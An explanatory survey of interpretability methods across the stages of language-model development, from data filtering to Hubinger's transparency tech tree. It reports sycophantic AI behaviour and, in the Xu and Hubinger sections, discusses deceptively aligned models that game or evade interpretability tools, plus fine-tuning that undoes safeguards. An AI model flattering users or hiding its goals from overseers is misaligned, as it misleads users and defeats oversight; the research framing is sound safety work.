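# Interpretability methods by stage of model development

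## How a language model is made and what each stage leaves to examine

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model has learned and how it produces its outputs. The field exists because developers don't write a modern AI model line by line. They set up a learning procedure that fills in billions of numbers, and no one chooses what those numbers mean. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widening gap between what these models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

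To build a language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers gather text, choose an architecture, train the model in several rounds, and release it. Each of these stages leaves something researchers can study. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* that most researchers have studied only the fully trained model, so much less is known about how it came to be that way.

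### The stages in order

Commercial developers keep most details of how they make their models private. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest public records of a recent model. It describes step by step how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, made the Olmo 3 family of models, which have 7 and 32 billion weights.

The team started with text mostly from the web. Filters for spam, repetition and language shrank the web pool by 84.6%, leaving 38.8 billion documents. The team then removed exact copies, near copies and repeated passages such as page footers, leaving 9.7 billion. Software sorted these into 480 groups by topic and estimated quality. To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and compared their results. High-quality pages could appear up to seven times. The final mix came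 to about 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The architecture is the network's design. Olmo 3, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer, which is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The design affects later study. For example, in three of every four layers, Olmo 3's attention reaches back only 4,096 tokens, so researchers looking for where the model copies directly from further back can skip those layers.

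The network also needs weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. In a simple spam filter, one weight might set how strongly the word "prize" counts as evidence of spam. Before training, a language model's weights are random and its output is gibberish.

During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. The loss measures how bad each prediction is. If the text reads "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.25, the loss on that word is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. With a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.69.

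A gradient step then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. Each weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased, and training moves the weight the opposite way. In the simplest version of the rule, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.0003 becomes 0.5 − 0.0003 × 2 = 0.4994. The smaller Olmo 3 model took one step for about every 4 million tokens, or well over a million steps in total. Developers normally discard each step's gradients once the weights have changed, but they keep a record of the loss and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), which a few developers publish.

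Mid-training is a shorter run on selected material, 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3, heavy in mathematics, code and questions with answers. A final stage of training on long documents taught Olmo 3 to handle longer inputs. Developers call the result a base model. The name can mislead because the Olmo team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training text, so their base model had already been trained on the kind of writing an assistant produces. Comparing it with the finished assistant therefore does not cleanly separate the effects of web text from those of instruction.

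Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines its usual parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good responses, and the model learns to predict those responses using the same loss function as before. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Some developers train a separate reward model on these pairs, then train the language model to score well with it, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

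Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores responses by a fixed rule instead of human preferences, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the correct one or a program passes its tests. The developer supplies only the prompts and the scoring method. The model writes the responses it learns from, so that text does not exist until training is under way.

For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. After the first release, the team continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days.

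| Stage | What it leaves to examine | Who normally has access |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | The corpus, the discarded text, the filtering rules | The developer |
| Architecture | The design, the initial random weights | The public for many designs; the developer for the initial weights |
| Pretraining | Checkpoints, loss records, gradients while training runs | The developer |
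| Mid-training | The selected text, more checkpoints, the base model | The developer; the public for some base models |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with model responses to imitate, a checkpoint | The developer |
| Preference training | Chosen and rejected responses, sometimes a reward model, a checkpoint | The developer |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, rewards, transcripts of the model's attempts, checkpoints | The developer |
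| Release | Final weights, outputs, activations in use | The developer; the public for open weights; users for their own conversations |

An open-weight release makes the final weights public. A fully open one, such as Olmo 3 or the Swiss model Apertus, also makes public most of what the other rows list. The extra access makes a large difference in practice. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied six open-weight base models but could follow post-training stage by stage in only three of them. For the other three, it could only compare the models before and after post-training.

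### What researchers look for inside a network

Training produces weights, and running the model produces activations: the numbers the network computes internally while it processes one input. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the activations after "Paris is lovely" differ from those after "Paris is burning". In a transformer, every position in the text has a long list of such numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds its own output to the list:

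new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

Because the layers only ever add, a researcher can split the final list into contributions from each of them. (Layers also rescale the numbers, which makes the split approximate.)

A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that represents something a person can name. Barez and colleagues illustrate the simplest case with a single neuron that is active at the word "blue" and almost silent elsewhere. Changing its value pushes the output towards or away from blue things. Real neurons are rarely this specific, and many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for directions, which are fixed combinations of many numbers in the activations. Adding one known direction to the activations makes a model more likely to refuse a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways.

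Researchers test whether activations contain a given piece of information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from the activations. They might record the activations at thousands of words, label each word as a noun or verb, and train the probe to tell the two apart. If it succeeds on new words, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it.

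Researchers using a probe must decide in advance what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder learns its own large dictionary of features. It is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few of these features. For example, it might rewrite a list of 4,000 numbers as 0.9 times a "French text" feature, plus 0.4 times a "legal language" feature, plus a handful of others, with the rest of the dictionary at zero. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models this way, though some of them play no part in what the model does.

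A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The standard example is a pair of attention heads, the units that make up an attention part. If a text mentions "Olga Petrenko" and later reaches "Olga" again, one head records which word came before each word, and the other uses that record to find the word that followed "Olga" earlier and raise the probability of "Petrenko".

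### Disclosure and technical insight

"Transparency" can refer to disclosure, meaning what a developer releases or reports about a model, or to technical insight, meaning an understanding of how the model works. Neither guarantees the other. Ai2 published Olmo 3's weights and training data, but nobody can tell from reading them how the model does arithmetic. A company may also study its own model in depth and publish nothing.

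This section focuses on technical insight and discusses disclosure only where missing access limits that insight. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that researchers without weights, training data and methods are left with a black box. Even generous releases can leave gaps. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that in Pythia, an older family of open models, the learning of word forms speeds up sharply within about the first 100 million training tokens. They could not check this in Olmo 3, which trains on 4 million tokens a step, because its public checkpoints start too late to cover those first 25 steps.

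### One behaviour followed through the stages

Assistants tend to flatter their users and agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and found that the term covers two behaviours. The first appears even in base models, which move towards B when a prompt contains a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and move further if the claim comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. The second is dropping a correct answer because the user objects to it. This is largely absent from base models, but every post-trained model in the study did it more than its base. Researchers can therefore ask different questions about the origin of sycophancy at each stage.

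- In the data: which texts flatter, and how many are there? Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, scored samples of the training data of three open models by how strongly they activated a sycophancy direction. For all three models the four highest-scoring data sets came from supervised fine-tuning. A high score is a reason for suspicion and no proof that the text caused the behaviour.
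- In the architecture: would another design make flattery easier to locate later? Random initial weights flatter nobody, so there is little else to ask.
- In pretraining: when does the model first represent flattery? Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found usable directions for character traits, this one included, within about the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining. Directions from early checkpoints could still push the finished assistant towards flattery. The true onset may be earlier, since the method needs a model that can already write coherent text.
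- In mid-training: does selected text shift the behaviour before assistant training starts? It seems to have done so in SmolLM3, a small open model, where Yang and colleagues found that most of the rise in agreement with users' opinions happened at this stage.
- In supervised fine-tuning: how much do the example responses teach? Across nine comparisons of model and test, checkpoints from this stage already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score that the same models had after preference training.
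- In preference training: do the ratings favour agreement, and does the model pick that up? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, gave public reward models prompts containing a user's mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of them, responses that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than responses that corrected it. Picking the top-scoring response then increased flattery on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of their nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The two results can both hold. The models in the nine comparisons learned from pairs without a separate reward model, and a push in one direction on a minority of prompts can disappear in an average.
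- In reinforcement learning: which of the model's own responses earned a reward, and did the flattering ones earn more? Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points here, more than at any other stage on that test. Yang and colleagues could not score the text behind the rise, because developers release the prompts and rewards of this stage without the model's responses.
- After release: does the model flatter real users, and what do its activations look like when it does? In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that had become excessively flattering, an episode recounted in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Users could see the flattery in the replies. Only OpenAI had the weights and activations needed to look for its cause inside the model.

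## Ways of classifying methods by stage

An interpretability method can belong to different stages depending on whether we classify it by when it is applied, which stage it explains, or when its results are used. For example, engineers who want to know why their assistant flatters people might take the finished model, estimate which fine-tuning examples taught it to flatter, and delete those examples before training the next version. They apply the method after training, use it to explain an effect of fine-tuning, and use the result to prepare data for another model.

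Researchers use "stage" to mean when someone applies a tool, which part of development the tool explains, or when someone uses the result. They often don't say which they mean, and this causes some of the disagreement between classification schemes. The table below classifies four methods in each sense. Corpus search looks up words or passages in the training text. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. Checkpoint analysis compares checkpoints of the same model. The fourth is a probe on the finished model.

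| Method | When someone applies it | What it explains | When someone uses the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus search | Before training, or afterwards to look up a model's output | The data | Before training, to remove text; after release, to check whether an answer repeats a training document |
| Influence functions | After the training in question | The effect of the data during pretraining or fine-tuning | Before training the next model, to filter its data |
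| Checkpoint analysis | During a run, or later if the developer kept the checkpoints | Pretraining or post-training | During the run, to change course; afterwards, to plan the next one |
| Probe on the finished model | After training | The finished model | Before release, as a test; after release, as a monitor |

The probe is easy to place because it stays near the end of development in every column. Influence functions are harder. Barez and colleagues classify them as post-hoc because researchers run them on a trained model, but they also propose using them to filter the training data of the next generation of models. A developer who looked only under "data" for ways to improve a data set would miss influence functions.

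### Before, during and after

Much of the research field of explainable AI concerns models that make single decisions, such as approving a loan or labelling an image. Surveys of the field often sort methods by whether they come before, during or after building a model. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI*, call these groups pre-modelling, in-modelling and post-modelling.

In one classification, the pre-modelling group covers collecting and classifying data, and choosing a simple model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. In-modelling covers models that produce explanations along with their answers. For example, a system that answers questions about photographs may also mark the parts of the picture that support its answer. Post-modelling covers methods for explaining a model that already exists. LIME, one of the best known, makes many small changes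 to an input, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Another method, the counterfactual explanation, shows a rejected loan applicant a small change that would have reversed the decision.

Long and colleagues put decision trees in pre-modelling because the developer picks the type of model before training it. Other versions of the scheme put them in the middle group because people read the model itself. Both choices make sense, but they use different meanings of "stage". Some other entries are harder to defend. For example, Long and colleagues also list rotating and flipping training images under pre-modelling, but this gives a model more varied examples without explaining anything about the data.

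Many authors use a simpler split between ante-hoc methods, which build an explainable model from the start, and post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compared eleven papers that classify explanation methods, and this was one of the few distinctions they shared. Their other categories varied much more. LIME, for instance, appeared under "surrogate models" in one paper, "explanation by simplification" in another and "feature importance" in a third. The split by stage is therefore fairly stable, but it is coarse, and a model can need both kinds of method. A small decision tree is ante-hoc explainable, but if it grows to thousands of branches, nobody can follow it without further tools.

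In *Toward Transparent AI*, a review of over 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the same split, under the names intrinsic and post hoc. They applied it after sorting methods by the part of the network each helps to explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations (patterns of activation across a layer). Under weights, for example, the intrinsic entry is continual learning, where some techniques make different weights specialise in different tasks. The post hoc entry is weight masking, where researchers search a trained network for the weights that matter to one task.

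One classification ranks stage second because engineers with a goal in mind usually care more about how a technique operates on a network than about whether it runs during or after training. That is fair when choosing a tool, but stage matters more when a developer is deciding what to keep, since nobody can analyse a deleted checkpoint.

None of these schemes has a group for studying a model as it learns. Bereska and Gavves (2024) added one, developmental interpretability, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. It covers how features and circuits form during training, including sudden changes. They compare it to evolutionary biology, where some features of an organism are easier to explain from its history than from its finished form. Their post-hoc group ranges from tracing one narrow behaviour in a large model to completely reverse-engineering a tiny one.

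Bereska and Gavves place intrinsic methods before training, while Räuker and colleagues place them during it. The classifications differ because these methods involve both stages. For example, a developer decides before training to add a penalty that keeps most neurons inactive, but the penalty takes effect as the model trains.

Barez and colleagues group methods by family rather than by stage. The families include feature extraction, circuit discovery, learning dynamics and training data attribution. Under learning dynamics, they distinguish studying training to explain the training itself from studying it to understand the model, for example by comparing checkpoints to decide between two explanations of how a circuit works.

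Their treatment of data is narrower. They include corpus search and influence functions when researchers apply them to a trained model, but leave out filtering and rebalancing a corpus, which they regard as safety interventions rather than ways to understand an existing model. They don't consider data attribution mechanistic, because it traces a behaviour to the training text without examining the computation in between. They cover it anyway because researchers increasingly combine it with analysis of the model's internals, using the analysis to suggest where a behaviour came from and then searching the data to check.

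Barez and colleagues also describe six broad research programmes, two of which concern training. Developmental Interpretability aims to explain how structures form. Interpretability Across Time aims to predict how a model will turn out and to intervene before it goes wrong. Researchers in both may study the same checkpoints, so the programmes differ mainly in how they use the results.

| Scheme | Groups | Place for studying data | Place for studying how a model learns |
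|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Pre-modelling, in-modelling, post-modelling | Pre-modelling | None |
| The split Speith found to be common | Ante-hoc, post-hoc | None | None |
| Räuker and colleagues | Part of the network, then intrinsic or post hoc | Outside their scope | None |
| Bereska and Gavves | Intrinsic, developmental, post-hoc | None | Developmental |
| Barez and colleagues | Families of methods | Attribution for trained models only | Learning dynamics |

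Only Long and colleagues have a group for studying data before any model exists. The last three surveys leave this out, perhaps because their subject is the inside of a network. The omission can still mislead a reader who assumes that one of these schemes covers everything a developer could examine.

### Three routes to a transparent model

Mark Xu's essay *Transparency Trichotomy* (2021) instead describes three ways to get a model that people understand, taken from earlier work by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Inspection means studying the trained model with tools. Training means rewarding the model, while it learns, for being understandable. Architecture means choosing a design that is understandable from the start.

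Xu judged each route by three criteria. Scalability is how well it works with larger models and more data. Gameability is how much a tool loses its value when something optimises against it. Quality is the kind and depth of understanding it gives.

Inspection was hard to scale at the time because it was mostly manual. In one study of an image classifier, researchers examined the 64 first-layer features and judged 28 to be Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle. Few teams could examine billions of weights this way. Automation might help, but Xu suspected that tools that scale easily would measure a proxy for understanding, which would be easier to game.

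Xu's main worry about gaming was a deceptively aligned model, which has its own goal and behaves well in training because it has inferred that it is being trained. Developers might make gaming harder by filtering out training data that would help a model do it. Xu believed that experiments would be needed to determine how much understanding inspection could eventually provide.

Training a model to be transparent requires a transparency score that a computer can calculate and add to the loss. This should scale well if the score doesn't depend on the model's size. But Xu thought such a score would have to be simple, so it would probably measure only whether a model has some simple property. Gradient descent may also find weights that raise the score without making the model any clearer, and a deceptive model might steer its own training. Xu expected the deceptive model to be the greater danger,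 though it was unclear how easily a model could influence its score. An existing method, tree regularisation, trains networks so that a simple decision tree can imitate them, but Xu did not think it made the networks any easier to interpret.

Xu knew of no transparent architecture that could compete with ordinary neural networks. Some designs were partly readable, such as MuZero, a game-playing system that uses neural networks to search through possible moves. People can follow some of that search. One of the networks is called the "value net", but nothing in its training guarantees that it calculates only the value of a position. Xu compared this with an experiment in which an automated process evolved an electronic circuit. One logic gate had no connection to the rest, yet the circuit stopped working when the gate was removed, because the circuit relied on unplanned physical effects. Heavy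 optimisation can make a design unreadable even if it is readable in ordinary use.

Methods used at different stages can support one another. A developer could train a network to form separate clusters of neurons so that inspectors can study each cluster on its own. A developer could also design an architecture that separates planning from judging outcomes, so that inspectors can check that the planning part has no preferences.

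One reader replied that the classification didn't matter, because all three routes have the same problem. Nobody knows what "understanding a model" means well enough to optimise for it safely. Someone inspecting a model might recognise a set of filters but miss that together they carry out a search. A developer using the training route doesn't know which score to train on, and a developer using the architecture route doesn't know which design features matter or whether separate clusters help.

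Xu largely agreed and conceded that the essay made almost no progress on that problem, but argued that the choice of route affects what kind of understanding to look for. This seems right, because someone training for transparency needs a definition that can be written as a formula, while an inspector can rely on judgement and revise it. The objection still applies to every scheme in this section, because knowing that a method belongs "before" or "after" training is not enough to judge whether it worked.

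### Hubinger's eight levels

Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) comes closer to providing a test of success. It lists eight things researchers might learn to do, roughly from easiest to hardest. "Tech tree" is a term from strategy games, in which players must unlock some technologies before others. Hubinger left out architecture because he expected it to help but not to be enough.

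Best-case transparency means understanding one chosen part of a model, such as what a particular attention head does. Worst-case transparency means answering a question about the whole model, such as whether any part of it plans to deceive people. To rule out deception, a worst-case result has to show that no component helps to plan it, and that it doesn't arise from harmless-looking components working together. A best-case result only settles whether one chosen component helps to plan a deception, so even a large number of them may not be enough to rule it out.

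Training-process transparency means understanding what happens during training, including when and why particular structures form.

Robust-to-training transparency means tools stay accurate when developers train a model on the tools' output. In Hubinger's example, a tool detects that a model's objective includes gold coins. Developers add a penalty whenever the tool detects this, and after more training it detects nothing. If the tool is robust, the objective no longer includes gold coins, but otherwise it may still include them in a form the tool can't detect.

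Hubinger also uses "deceptive" to mean something narrower than saying false things. A deceptive model understands something about its own training and uses that understanding to look aligned, that is, to seem to have the goals its developers intended.

These terms form a grid:

| | Inspecting a trained model | Understanding the training process | Tools that survive training on their output |
|---|---|---|---|
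| Best case | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Worst case, model not deceptive | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| Worst case, model deceptive | Merged into level 7 | Level 7 | Level 8 |

The columns match the three senses of "stage" fairly well. Inspection is about when someone applies a tool, training-process transparency is about what the tool explains, and robustness to training matters because of how developers use the result.

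1. Best-case inspection. Researchers can explain most of the important parts of most trained models. Hubinger thought this the most achievable level, with scale as the only new obstacle. It offers no guarantee against deception, since a deceptive model could simply avoid thinking about deceiving anyone most of the time.
2. Best-case training-process transparency. Researchers can explain most of the important changes during training and what in the data or the loss caused them. Hubinger's leading example was the discovery that induction heads appear in an abrupt phase of training.
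3. Best-case robust-to-training transparency. Developers can train a model to show some property of a part, according to their tools, and the part really has it. Hubinger saw almost no progress here in 2022 and suggested an experiment. Take a measure associated with attention heads that copy text, train a small model until all its heads count as copying heads, and see whether some have found a way to do other work.
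4. Worst-case inspection of non-deceptive models. Researchers can reliably tell whether a model contains something anywhere, such as knowledge of a given fact, as long as the model isn't trying to hide it. Hubinger recommended practising with auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another looks for it.
5. Worst-case training-process transparency for non-deceptive models. Researchers can also explain why the thing they found is there. If a model has developed a goal, they can identify what in its training produced that goal.
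6. Worst-case robust-to-training transparency for non-deceptive models. Developers can reliably prevent a model from thinking in a particular way, provided it never becomes deceptive. Hubinger described this as the point where solving alignment comes "solidly within reach".
7. Worst-case training-process transparency for deceptive models. Researchers can detect deception as it develops, even though the model is trying to evade their tools. They may still be unable to remove it.
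8. Worst-case robust-to-training transparency for deceptive models. Developers can train the deception away and know that it has gone.

### Why the later levels depend on the earlier ones

Level 2 requires level 1 because researchers can't explain how a model changed without understanding it at at least one moment. Hubinger expected level 3 to require level 2 because gradient descent will exploit any weakness in a tool. If a training step raises the transparency score, the model may have become more transparent, or the step may have exploited a flaw in the score. Researchers can tell which happened if they understand why the step changed the weights it did.

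Level 1 also lets researchers check broad claims about a model against particular circuits. If they have never properly understood a single component, they can easily fool themselves about the whole model.

Hubinger saw two ways to get from best-case to worst-case understanding. Researchers could keep explaining parts of the model until none were left unexplained, or they could reach level 3 first and use their tools to train the model to be transparent everywhere. Hubinger thought the second way was easier, but this is a guess, so level 4 doesn't strictly require level 3. Hubinger also acknowledged that reaching the earlier levels doesn't guarantee the later ones, that each level will probably be achieved in parts, and that people can usefully work on level 4 now. These qualifications leave a fairly modest claim, that progress on the lower levels should speed up progress on the higher ones.

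Interpretability tools have to withstand gradient descent at level 6 and the model itself at level 7. Hubinger thought gradient descent would be easier to withstand because it works in simple, local steps that researchers could learn to follow, even though it acts directly on the weights and uses far more computing power than the model does when it runs. A deceptive model may be at least as clever as a person. It could plan to behave well until something very strange happens and only then reconsider, which would require no knowledge of its own weights or of the tools in use. Hubinger compared this to people learning to beat a lie detector by changing how they think.

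The tools at levels 4 and 5 work only on models that aren't deceptive, but researchers at those levels can't tell whether a model is deceptive. Level 6 may offer a way around this problem through what Hubinger called precursor checking. Developers train away something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, instead of searching for deception itself. This works only if deception does require it, and Hubinger doubted that a short planning horizon would be enough to prevent deception. A model that plans only a short way ahead might still cooperate with later versions of itself and act much like one that plans far ahead.

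Only one cell in the grid, inspecting a finished, deceptive model, has no level of its own. Hubinger merged it into level 7 because he suspected that the only hope of understanding such a model is to understand how it was trained. A model that hides its intentions perfectly by the end of training may have had to plan this earlier, when researchers could still see it planning.

A reader questioned this, arguing that always catching the planning during training would solve the problem of inspecting deceptive models, but is not necessarily the only way to solve it. The reader added that the merger rests on an intuition, and that the tree might need redrawing if the intuition is wrong.

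The reader's argument is stronger, since Hubinger gives one possible method and no reason to rule out others. More recent judgements don't resolve the disagreement. Barez and colleagues rate the robustness to deception of both their training-focused programmes as "unknown". They rate trying to reverse-engineer a model completely as "high", but nobody has yet done that for a large model. The answer matters most to people outside the companies that develop AI. If Hubinger is right, an outside auditor who receives only the final weights can't rule out deception, however good their tools are.

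## Inspecting the data before training

Data inspection means examining training data to find out what a model is likely to learn from it. A developer can do this before any model exists, when bad documents are still easy to remove. Training datasets can be too large for people to read in full, so inspectors rely on search engines, classifiers and other models. Reading Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents at one per second, for example, would take about 300 years.

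### Searching trillions of tokens

The simplest question about a corpus is whether a phrase appears in it, and how often. Scanning the whole text for every query is slow, and counting every phrase in advance is practical only for short ones. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of a table of all five-token sequences in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus at 28 terabytes, and tables of longer sequences would be far larger. It uses a suffix array instead.

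A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end. The word "banana" has six. To build the array, a computer sorts them alphabetically and keeps only their starting positions, counted from zero:

| Place in order | Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 5 |
| 2 | ana | 3 |
| 3 | anana | 1 |
| 4 | banana | 0 |
| 5 | na | 4 |
| 6 | nana | 2 |

The suffix array is the last column: 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2. All suffixes that begin with "an" sit next to each other, in places 2 and 3 of the array, so "an" occurs twice in the text, at positions 3 and 1. The computer finds each end of this block by looking at the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes about 40 halvings. Search time grows in proportion to L + log N, where L is the length of the phrase and N is the length of the corpus, so doubling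 the corpus adds only one halving.

Infini-gram does this with tokens instead of letters. Each token takes two bytes and each starting position takes five, so the index needs seven bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for the 1.4-trillion-token corpus. One machine with 128 processor cores built it in about two days. Counting a phrase of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues indexed four public corpora this way, totaling 5 trillion tokens.

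They also measured how much of ordinary writing already exists in a corpus. For each token in a new document, they found the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the corpus and checked which token followed it there. This method predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a method limited to five-token sequences. The typical matching run was six tokens long. A short phrase from a model's output will therefore often appear in the training data by chance, which matters for tools such as OLMoTrace that search the corpus for text from a model's outputs.

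Exact search also misses paraphrases and translations, so a dangerous recipe may still be in the data even if a search for it finds nothing.

### What audits have found

Duplication is the easiest problem to measure, and duplicates made up three-quarters of Olmo 3's filtered web documents. Repetition affects privacy as well as training cost. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that it strongly increases memorisation, and *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) builds on that result.

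Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions leak into the training data, so a model may score well by remembering the answers. Developers usually check for it by looking for long stretches of text that appear in both. Before their tests, Liu and colleagues dropped every training document that overlapped too much with the test documents. They point out that nobody has settled what counts as contamination, since an identical sentence may be a leaked test item or just a common quotation.

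O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that audits have also found toxic and abusive material in the corpora used to train language models. How much an audit finds depends heavily on its rule for counting, so its percentages are hard to interpret without that rule's error rates. O'Brien and colleagues searched a web corpus of about 410 million documents for text related to biological weapons. A list of suspicious keywords flagged 8.42% of the documents. A classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and rated only 0.94% of the corpus as more likely than not to be relevant. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web text, the keywords caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents they flagged were irrelevant.

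### Describing a dataset with a model's own features

Keyword search finds only what someone thought to look for. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead ran documents through a language model and recorded which of its features became active. The model is used only to process the documents, so it needn't be the one that wrote them or the one that will be trained on them.

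One method uses Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-weight model from Meta, and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. It records each feature's highest activation in each document. To compare two datasets, it calculates the share of documents in each where a feature is active, then subtracts one share from the other. If a "mentions of dogs" feature is active in 30% of one dataset's documents and 10% of the other's, the difference is 20 points. The largest differences become hypotheses about how the datasets differ, which another language model then checks against the text.

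On datasets with known differences, such as film descriptions sorted by genre, the top features mostly matched those differences. On real model outputs, the method found larger differences than a language model did when asked to compare the texts directly, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. It also found pairs of features that unexpectedly occur together. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial documents, including Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method recovered the planted patterns, while a language model reading the same collection found them in only some shuffled orders of the documents.

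The result most useful to developers involved Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Jiang and colleagues searched its post-training data for odd correlations and found that the model had learned to add the phrase "I hope it is correct" in response to mathematics prompts in a particular format.

The method depends on its dictionary. About 4,000 features had no usable description, possibly because Goodfire, which made the dictionary, had removed many features that represent harmful content. A safety inspector would want those features in particular.

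### What preference data and graders reward

Preference data rarely include the rater's reason for choosing a response. A developer can look for possible reasons by treating the chosen and rejected responses as two datasets and comparing their features. Suppose numbered lists appear in 40% of chosen responses and 25% of rejected ones. Raters may like lists, or they may like long answers, which contain more lists. To test these explanations, the developer can write pairs of responses that differ only in whether they use a list, and have raters or a reward model score them.

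Shapira and colleagues tested reward models for flattery in a similar way. A developer can run such a test before using the reward model in reinforcement learning, while the flaw is still easy to fix.

Before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers can inspect only the tasks and the grader that scores the answers. They can test the grader on answers of known quality to check, for example, that it passes a correct answer in an unusual format and fails a program that merely prints the expected test results.

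Another check is whether a model can pass a task without doing it as intended. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of biology knowledge related to weapons. Random guessing would score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%, and three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. WMDP-Bio is a test, but a training run that rewarded correct answers to such questions would have the same weakness, because the model could earn much of the reward by learning what correct answers tend to look like. These checks catch only the shortcuts that someone thinks to try, and the model will try many others during training.

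### Removing hazardous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* directly tests whether removing text from the training data prevents a model from learning what it would have learned from that text. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on differently filtered versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and the same design, and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter had two stages. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in, so almost 92% of the corpus never needed the second stage. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reviewed the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more of the terms. Even the full two-stage version added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

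The team tested hazardous knowledge with questions that models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also used a completion test, in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in mid-training | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, completion | General knowledge |
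|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models scored at about chance on the completion test but stayed above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because they could still use hints in the options.

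The larger benefit of filtering was that the missing knowledge was hard to restore. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

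Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in the prompt. They answered questions about a paper well when given its abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning together with hazardous text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that a determined attacker could fine-tune for more than 10,000 steps. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, since the benchmark and its document collection cost over $200,000 to make.

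### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even if only one sentence is a problem. In 2019, OpenAI found that GPT-2, an early language model, had learned some French from fragments quoted in English pages. Removing all the French with a document filter would have meant deleting many useful English pages.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of related subjects such as biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

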